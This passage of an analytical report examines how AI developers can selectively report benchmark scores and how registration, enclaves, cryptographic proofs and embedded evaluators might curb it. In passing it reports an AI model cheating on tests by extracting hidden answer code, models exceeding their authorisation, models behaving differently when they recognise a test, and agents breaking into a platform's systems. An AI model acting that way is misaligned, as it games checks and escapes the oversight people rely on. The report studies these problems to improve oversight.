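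A developer can also leave out tasks. OpenAI once ran only 477 of those 500 problems, which Epoch AI attributes to technical trouble. If a model solved 70% of the 477 and would have failed the other 23, its full score would be 66.8%. The omission would then have raised the score by only about 3 points, but dropping 100 hard problems could raise it far more.

Companies have the most latitude in choosing which tests to publish. *GardenBench* (2026) describes how they can report the benchmarks on which a model did well and omit the rest. Suppose two equally good models take 20 tests and each comes first on ten of them by luck. Each developer could then publish only the ten tests that its own model won.

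The choice of which AI model grades a test can have little effect on the scores. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a second AI model regraded the answers of nine models on 22 cybersecurity tasks, and no model's overall score changed by more than 0.22 percentage points.

Every test requires choices about method, so making them isn't misconduct. A developer has a good defence if it settled the method before seeing the results, or if it tells readers what else it tried. It is concealing results if it picks a method because of the score and readers have no way of knowing that other scores existed.

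### One model, 62.7% or 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, run by the ARC Prize Foundation. In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives all twelve results:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
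|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

Both harnesses are defensible. About five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had argued for its own settings because its products use them. Those settings had raised the score of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because it treats every model alike, but publishes and labels both results.

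According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports misleadingly compared scores from different harnesses. They set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol.

OpenAI's announcement of Astra also shows that published scores can change within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. A draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the live page gave 99.99%. These are close to the foundation's results at maximum and high effort, respectively, so OpenAI probably switched to the better of the two. That would fit the page's disclaimer that scores are "the maximum at any effort".

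The scores of rival models changed more. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra stayed at 97.6%, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's lead therefore grew from 9.8 points to 19.6, then fell to 14.6. Other corrections favoured Anthropic. OpenAI told Forlini that most tests vary by a few points and that it had changed the figures to give its best estimates. Deliberate selection is hard to establish because the corrections went in both directions, but most readers would not have known that the numbers had changed.

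### Eleven hours or more than 270

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need for it, that the model completes half the time. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

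| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting attempts in which the model cheated as failures probably understates its ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

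METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. A developer that published only the largest figure would have made Sol look 24 times as capable as it does under the usual rule, without inventing anything. METR and ARC Prize disclosed their alternatives, so neither case is evidence of wrongdoing.

### Why the best of ten looks better than it is

Even with a fixed harness and scoring rule, a developer can gain a few points by testing several variants and publishing the highest score. Suppose ten variants would each average 70% over many tests. In a single test, their scores would vary by chance around 70%, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

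The highest of the ten scores is below a given value only if all ten are. If Φ(z) is the chance that one score is less than z standard deviations above the average, the chance that the highest score is below that same value is Φ(z)^10. The expected highest score is 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so the published score will be about 73, which is 3 points too high.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected overstatement |
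|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |

The gain grows slowly with the number of attempts, so most of it comes from the first few. If the variants really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. When real differences and luck each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten is expected to score 4.4 points above the average, and about half of that is real. Choosing the best variant is then sensible engineering, but advertising it with the same test result used to choose it overstates its ability, because that result includes luck.

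*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collected 60 improvements that papers had claimed on benchmarks graded by an AI model and converted them to a scale from 0 to 5. The median improvement was 0.28, smaller than the measurement error on any of the benchmarks the paper examined.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best evidence of this practice comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could privately test many variants there and publish only the one they preferred. They collected thousands of match-ups between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google.

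To see how much luck affected the ratings, Singh and colleagues entered the same model on the leaderboard twice under different names. The two copies were rated 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other companies or teams could fit in that gap. Two slightly different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The stated margins of error for the identical copies imply a standard deviation of about 11 rating points. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good variants would, on average, rate about 21 points too high. This is only a rough guide to what Meta gained, since its variants surely differed and may have received more or fewer votes. The paper's simulation doesn't give a consistent estimate either, because the reported gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

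Singh and colleagues didn't have the ratings of Meta's private variants, so they could show that Meta had the opportunity to select among them, but not what effect selection had. Several of them disclose that they work for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, every published score could be genuine even though no single model achieved them all. Meta had denied in 2025 that it boosted the scores by testing an internal version. LeCun's remark is a strong sign of selective reporting in this case, but it doesn't establish how common the practice is.

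### Developers' scores against independent reruns

Comparisons with outside tests have produced conflicting results. Epoch AI compared the scores that developers published for eight models, one per company, with its own runs on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions. No model's published score differed significantly from Epoch AI's result. The developers' scores were 0.7 points higher on average, and Epoch AI's standard errors imply a 95% interval from about −1.2 to 2.5 for that difference.

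That is good evidence against large overstatements on this benchmark, but it doesn't rule out overstatements of a point or two. Large ones are unlikely on GPQA Diamond anyway, because the harness does little in a multiple-choice test.

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project from a research fellowship, found a larger gap. Across 194 pairs of scores for the same model and benchmark, the developer's score averaged 5.0 points higher than the independent one (confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

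This estimate is less reliable than its narrow interval suggests. An AI model matched the pairs, and the project's audit found 27 problems with the methods. SPAR's *How We Built This* also describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0 unless a few very large gaps raised it.

Independent scores can also be too low. When Epoch AI ran open models through various hosting services, some services returned errors or cut answers short, and these problems were worst for newer models. An evaluator who marks those answers wrong will make an honest developer seem to exaggerate. These failures may account for some of the 5 points, and developers giving their models more time or better tools may account for some of the rest.

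A rerun may also test a different model than the developer did. In 2025 Epoch AI got about 10% for OpenAI's o3 on a mathematics benchmark, well below the company's highest claim. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch's, and that the version it released used less computing power than the one it had tested earlier. The highest claim was therefore a poor guide to the released model's performance, though not necessarily false.

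In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. Some of these differences could be due to chance, which the 5% threshold doesn't account for, and the count doesn't show whether developers reported the higher scores.

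Missing details make such gaps hard to explain. In the same collection, developers' results included none of the basic settings needed to repeat a test, while independent results included 17% of them on average. Some settings may have been lost when the database was compiled. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only eight of 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download included any third-party evaluation. Twenty-two took at least some scores for rival models from other reports, so differences between models' scores could be due to different test methods.

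*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether leading developers publish scores only on benchmarks where their models do well. It estimated models' abilities from nine benchmarks on which these developers had published scores, and again from ten on which they had not. Selective reporting should make the first estimates higher, but there was no significant difference. The comparison is crude because a benchmark counted as published if a single leading developer had reported it once, so the first group could include benchmarks that most developers had left out.

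### Tests on which a low score is good

Developers also test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or would break rules to finish a task. A low score on these tests is reassuring, so a developer that wants to look good has reason to report its lowest-scoring variant. Among ten equally dangerous variants, the one with the lowest score would look about 3 points safer than it is.

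When a test measures a dangerous skill, a weak harness helps a developer who wants to report a low score. If ARC-AGI-3 had been such a test, a developer could have reported Astra's 17.5% at low effort on the Standard harness and left out the 99.9%. Similarly, a developer could cite 11.3 hours from METR's figures for Sol, since that number would reassure people worried about what the model can do.

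Readers can rarely check how hard testers tried to draw out a model's abilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that many developers' reports on chemical and biological tests gave only basic information about this, and that readers may need more to judge whether a score is close to what the model can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, lists selective testing and disclosure among the existing problems.

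A developer that writes its own test chooses the tasks and decides what counts as a failure. For Astra's launch, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its authorisation when given a difficult or impossible task. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. The improvement may well be real, but outsiders would need access to the test to confirm it.

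An investigator looking for bias across many results has to analyse capability and danger scores separately, because biases in opposite directions can cancel out. If developers overstate capability scores by 3 points and understate danger scores by 3, the average gap between reported and actual scores is zero across equal numbers of each.

### Whether the Chinese methods would work

The clustering test worked on city air because every city reported a figure every day against the same limit, so a single year could produce a count like Chengdu's 52 to 0. An AI developer might publish a handful of results near any given limit in a year. Suppose seven danger scores are close to one, six just under and one just over. If either side were equally likely, the chance of a split at least that uneven in either direction would be:

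2 × (7 + 1) / 2^7 = 16/128 = 1/8

That happens by chance far too often to support an accusation. A split as uneven as six results under the limit and none over would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but selection would have to be nearly complete to produce it. If selection only raised the chance of a result falling under the limit to two in three, an investigator would need roughly 70 results near the limit for a good chance of detecting it.

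Capability benchmarks usually have no official passing score. Developers instead try to beat a rival's score, which changes with each release. Even if many models scored just above the previous leader, that alone would not show selective reporting, because developers can keep improving a model until it passes that score, just as coal plants can use scrubbers to bring their actual emissions under a limit.

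*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) tested whether researchers who used AI methods were more likely to omit computing costs when the method had performed poorly, and found no such link in 1,122 cases (p = 0.81). This test was possible because the performance was known even where the cost was missing. When a developer withholds a benchmark score, an investigator would need the missing score itself to run the same test.

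Independent reruns are a more promising way to detect selective reporting, as satellite measurements were for the coal plants. If ten developers each overstated one model's score by 3 points, and each comparison had a standard error of 2.5 points, the average gap between reported and rerun scores would be 3.8 standard errors from zero. Ten models would therefore be enough, provided the reruns used the developers' settings and had no bias of their own. Without those settings, a gap could just as easily come from a different harness or a faulty connection as from selective reporting.

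Reruns also need access and money. One full run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $50,000. An outsider can't test a variant that the company never released, or use a private test without permission. METR had early access to Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information.

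Even a perfect rerun could show only that a published score was too high, not how many variants the developer had tried or which unflattering tests it had left out. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants only because Meta ran its private tests on a public website instead of its own computers.

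## Whether automated, directly transmitted AI tests would reduce selective reporting

Someone outside an AI company could count the tests it never published only if they received every result as soon as the test finished, much as China's central government receives readings from city stations.

Nobody appears to have worked out what China's pollution monitors imply for AI testing, so the parallels drawn here are inferences from the Chinese studies and haven't been tested in experiments with AI developers. The closest existing work covers related points only briefly. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists environmental regulation among the fields with continuous monitoring, but leaves the lessons to future work. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that auditors can lose their independence when the organisations they audit select or pay them. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026)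 borrows a concept from vehicle-emissions law to describe models that behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) also mentions this problem, which secure transmission can't solve.

### One test from registration to publication

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into a protected computer network. It plans 40 runs and will add safeguards if the model succeeds in at least 20% of them. A fully automatic pipeline would work like this:

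1. Before the first run, the developer registers the harness, the number of runs and the scoring rule with an outside body.
2. It also registers a digital fingerprint of the model.
3. The test runs on hardware that the developer can't interfere with.
4. The hardware signs a record of each run and sends it straight to the outside body.
5. The outside body compares the records it has received with the 40 runs on the register.
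6. It publishes the success rate and the number of missing runs.

Each of these techniques exists in some form, but no developer of a leading model is known to use all of them together.

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing one number among the billions in a model produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly build another model with the same string. Hashing is an old and reliable technique that takes little computing power.

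If a test plan has to stay secret until after the test, the tester can also publish a hash of it beforehand and the plan itself afterwards, so that anyone can check that the plan did not change. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a blockchain-based scheme of this kind for benchmark scores. In its pilot study, AI graders changed some of their scores after seeing information that had been hidden from them, which is a reason to keep graders blind as well.

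Registration would stop developers from benefiting from lucky scores. If a developer has to register the best-scoring of its ten variants and test it again, the new score will be right on average.

However, even with registration, a developer could try several harnesses in private and register the one with which the model does worst at breaking into networks. Since the harness can change a score as much as it did on ARC-AGI-3, the outside body needs a say in which one is used. Otherwise, the developer can still register a biased choice.

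### Hardware the developer can't alter

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer with encrypted memory. Even the machine's owner can't read or change what happens inside it. The chip holds a secret key that nobody can extract, and uses it to sign a statement identifying the software loaded in the enclave. Someone far away can check that signature, which is called remote attestation. The technology is mature for smaller jobs. According to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), phones use it to protect fingerprint and face recognition, and cloud companies sell it as "confidential computing".

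Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that runs AI tests in an enclave (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). The enclave starts from published software and creates a new encryption key. The developer uses this key to send in its model, and the auditor uses it to send in the questions and scoring program, so neither sees what the other sent. The enclave then runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, questions and program to a single overall result. The statement goes into a public log.

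They tried this with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to fit into the enclave's memory. The table compares this setup with the same compressed model on an ordinary processor and with the uncompressed model on a graphics processor, the usual hardware for AI. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Hardware | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Correct answers on a multiple-choice test |
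|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's introduction gives the ratio as 21.7, but that is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the graphics processor.

Speed is a bigger obstacle than money. If each of the 40 runs used a million tokens, the test would cost $2,320 in the enclave and $48 on the graphics processor. A developer could easily afford either, but each run would take more than six days in the enclave, compared with about 83 minutes on the graphics processor.

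Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on graphics processors with built-in enclaves could cut the overhead to about fivefold, but they didn't build one. At the time, such an enclave couldn't span several graphics processors, so it couldn't hold the largest models.

Compression can also distort the test result. The enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two are equally capable. The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on the multiple-choice test. A similar loss on a test of dangerous skills would make the original model look safer than it is.

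Everyone involved must also trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from different manufacturers. An attacker would then have to break all of them to fake a result, but breaking one could still expose the developer's model.

### Proofs that don't depend on the hardware

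A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) explains that it lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a developer could prove that "the model with this hash answers 412 of these 500 questions correctly", and anyone could check the proof without seeing the model.

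*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on a sample of real models, keeping the models private and the questions public. The drawback is that it takes a lot of computing, because the developer has to express the model's calculations as a huge arithmetic circuit and then prove that it evaluated the circuit correctly. Schnabl and colleagues describe this as orders of magnitude slower than their own method, which was already very slow.

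Neither technique prevents selective reporting by itself. A developer could generate valid proofs for ten variants, all with genuine scores, then delete nine and publish only the luckiest result.

### When six runs go missing

The pipeline can make deletions visible by recording its runs in a hash chain, a log in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. If someone removes entry 17, the hash stored in entry 18 no longer matches the entry before it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a framework that uses such a chain to record changes to an AI model.

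A developer that holds the only copy of the log could still delete an entry and rebuild the chain after it. Immediately sending each entry to an outside body prevents this. The outside body also needs to know how many runs to expect, because the chain can't reveal a run that the developer never logged.

Suppose 34 of the 40 registered runs arrive, and the model succeeded in 5 of them. The success rate now depends on what happened in the other six:

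| Treatment of the six missing runs | Calculation | Success rate | Compared with the 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 5/34 | 14.7% | Below |
| Count them as failures | 5/40 | 12.5% | Below |
| Count them as successes | 11/40 | 27.5% | Above |

The model would reach the threshold if it had succeeded in three or more of the six missing runs. If computer faults removed those runs at random, the chance of three or more successes among them is about 4.5%, assuming the model succeeds 14.7% of the time. If someone at the company saw the results and removed successful runs, the chance could be close to 100%. The outside body can't tell from the number of missing runs which of these happened.

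Counting missing runs as successes removes any benefit from hiding them, although it also penalises honest developers for technical faults. China's rule for chimney monitors requires valid data for only 75% of a plant's operating hours. A similar rule for AI tests would accept 34 runs out of 40 and ignore the other six.

A fairer rule might let the developer repeat a run if a fault stopped it before anyone could see the result. Developers can have honest reasons for gaps in testing. After incidents during its own testing, Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

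The enclave in Attestable Audits doesn't rule out selective reporting, because Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that stop the system from working. A developer that controls the power supply or the network could keep a bad result from reaching the log. The enclave could encrypt each result so that only the outside body could read it. The developer could still block a message, but wouldn't know whether it was hiding a success or a failure. This protection would be weaker if the developer had already tried the same tasks in private and knew roughly what to expect.

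*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulated firms that delay reports, lose data or switch to a more flattering definition. Its proposals include a minimum number of samples. The simulation can help compare rules, but it doesn't model what firms stand to gain or estimate how often real firms do these things.

Even complete data might be inconclusive. With 5 successes in 34 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 6% to 30%. At the same observed rate, the developer would need roughly 200 runs to be reasonably confident that the true rate was below 20%. Missing runs matter most in a test this small, because a few of them can change the result.

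### How early the protection has to start

Reported PM10 jumped when China's cities switched to direct transmission. This is encouraging, but the switch also brought online checks and hourly publication, which may explain part of the increase.

Chimney monitors show the limits of direct transmission, because the firm's own equipment calculates the figure before the protected upload begins. In an AI test, the developer similarly chooses the prompts, tools and time limit before the enclave signs anything. If the developer gives the model too little time to break into the network, the enclave will still sign and transmit the low success rate.

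Direct transmission would therefore work best against a developer that discards or changes results after seeing them, and much less well against one that sets up a weak test. The outside body could reduce the risk of a weak test by choosing the settings itself, or by running part of the test with its own harness and comparing the results, as inspectors do when they bring a portable instrument to a power plant.

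### Who pays the outside body

China's environment ministry paid the private operators of the city stations, but some cities appear to have gained influence over the operators by buying other services from them. An AI evaluator's independence may likewise depend on its other business with the developer as well as on who pays for the evaluation.

The consulting firm Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator (a tester who works inside the company), has both kinds of tie. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. These ties don't show that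 Accenture will be lenient, but they mean it has business with Anthropic to lose.

The best evidence on how to reduce such dependence comes from India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audited systematically reported emissions just below the limit when the true levels were typically higher. The trial covered 473 plants in Gujarat. At 233 of them, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds impact evaluations, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, among other changes. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their emissions.

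A central funding pool would be fairly easy to copy, such as through a levy on developers. Random assignment would be harder because far fewer organisations can test a leading AI model than can measure the dust in a chimney. A lottery among four or five evaluators would often assign a developer the same one again. Evaluators would also depend on developers for access. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, pointed to the lack of a viable business model for evaluators.

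### Tests that developers can prepare for

AI developers could respond to an automated test much as Chinese cities did when they concentrated their clean-up near monitoring stations. If the test used the same 500 questions every year, a developer could train its models on similar questions and report a real improvement that didn't extend to other tasks.

Even without any such preparation, test results may not carry over to ordinary use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, says it is "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative beyond the tested settings. The article also quotes other evaluators with similar doubts.

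The obvious remedy is to draw each test at random from a large secret collection of questions. Enclaves help because the auditor can load the questions without showing them to the developer, whereas in an ordinary test through its own servers, the developer can read them all. New questions make it harder to compare results from year to year, so the outside body would probably have to keep some questions unchanged and watch for models that do much better on those than on new ones.

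### Testing the model that people use

A developer could submit a well-behaved version of a model for testing and sell a different version, much as the textile firm in Xuancheng gave its analyser clean water.

Attestable Audits includes a safeguard against swapping in a different model after testing. When a customer sends a question, an enclave checks that the model has the same hash as the one tested, and signs a statement linking the answer to that model and its test result. The customer can compare this statement with the public log. The check would also catch an accidental mix-up of two versions.

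Customers can't yet do this with the main cloud services. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon sell enclaves, but that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock lets customers run AI models inside them through its ordinary interface.

A matching hash shows only that the numbers inside the model are the same. The instructions, tools and filters around the model also affect what it does. If a developer tested a model with a strict filter and sold it without one, customers would still see a matching hash. The signed record would have to cover the instructions, tools and filters as well.

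The most dangerous use of a model may happen before customers get it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version couldn't have caught incidents such as July's, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the software platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A pipeline attached only to finished models would miss such problems, just as a chimney monitor switched on months after the boiler started would miss the earlier emissions.

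### Why some testing needs people

Automation protects a measurement from tampering, but it can't make it useful. In November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations on safety tests and warned that small choices can change the results, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. It also noted that a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail people who need help. Ryan reports that Anthropic wants subject experts to help decide what a good answer is.

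A good tester also adapts to the model's answers. If one is strange, the tester can ask a follow-up question, read the record of the model's reasoning or invent a new test. Many risks only appear this way, since people who misuse a model often work up to a harmful request over several messages. Testers can't adapt like this if a plan fixes every run in advance.

Registering every experiment could reduce the amount of testing. Researchers run many rough experiments that are never meant for publication, and paperwork for each one would slow them down. A developer might also relabel its experiments as "debugging" to keep them off the register. Chinese plants could have avoided monitoring in a similar way by moving production to boilers without monitors.

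Confidentiality is another difficulty. A complete record of a successful network attack could help someone repeat it, and a published set of questions soon becomes useless as a test. Developers also worry about trade secrets. Enclaves can protect the questions and the model during a test, but the outside body would need strong security of its own to store full records of the model's actions.

These are good reasons not to automate all testing, but most of them don't apply to the few results that a release decision depends on. A developer could register the 40 network attacks and leave its researchers free to explore. People could also still make the difficult scoring decisions, provided the raw records had already been sent outside the company. No automatic rule settles how to count cheating, as METR's conflicting estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. But if an outside body already holds all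 the runs, the developer can't hide the least convenient ones, and others can recalculate the result.

### What developers have agreed to

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR, the accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices.

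The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about who would control the findings. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

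On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring of models |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its trained models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

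Embedded evaluators have considerable access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR examine versions of the model from different stages of training, along with records of training, tests and monitoring. METR would set its own priorities within the selected training run. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) announces a six-person team for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

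Critics say the assessors' access falls well short of an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of the research teams. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the article describes largely match the assessors' own announcements.

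Conversations with staff can reveal selective reporting because an employee may know about a test that isn't recorded in the files an assessor receives. Apollo Research can publish what it learns this way only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

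Redactions could become a new form of selective reporting, and recent reports differ in how visible their redactions are. METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring system but published only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose where it had done so. Anthropic also redacted important findings from METR's later study of AI research at the company, but METR told readers that some of the findings behind its conclusions were missing, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers could therefore tell that there was a gap, as they now can when an hour is missing from a Chinese city station's record.

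Governments also test some models. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with government institutes in the United States and Britain, and its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute found two security flaws in an OpenAI product. Such tests give an outside body its own results, but they do not give it a record of the results from the developer's tests.

None of the terms that the companies and assessors had described by late November 2026 requires a developer to register its tests beforehand or send every result directly to an outside body. METR's access to OpenAI's test records comes closest, but METR has to look for the results in files that OpenAI keeps, and OpenAI has agreed to this for one training run. Illinois is due to require outside audits of AI developers from 2028, but an auditor who arrives after the tests have finished still has to rely on the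 records the developer kept.
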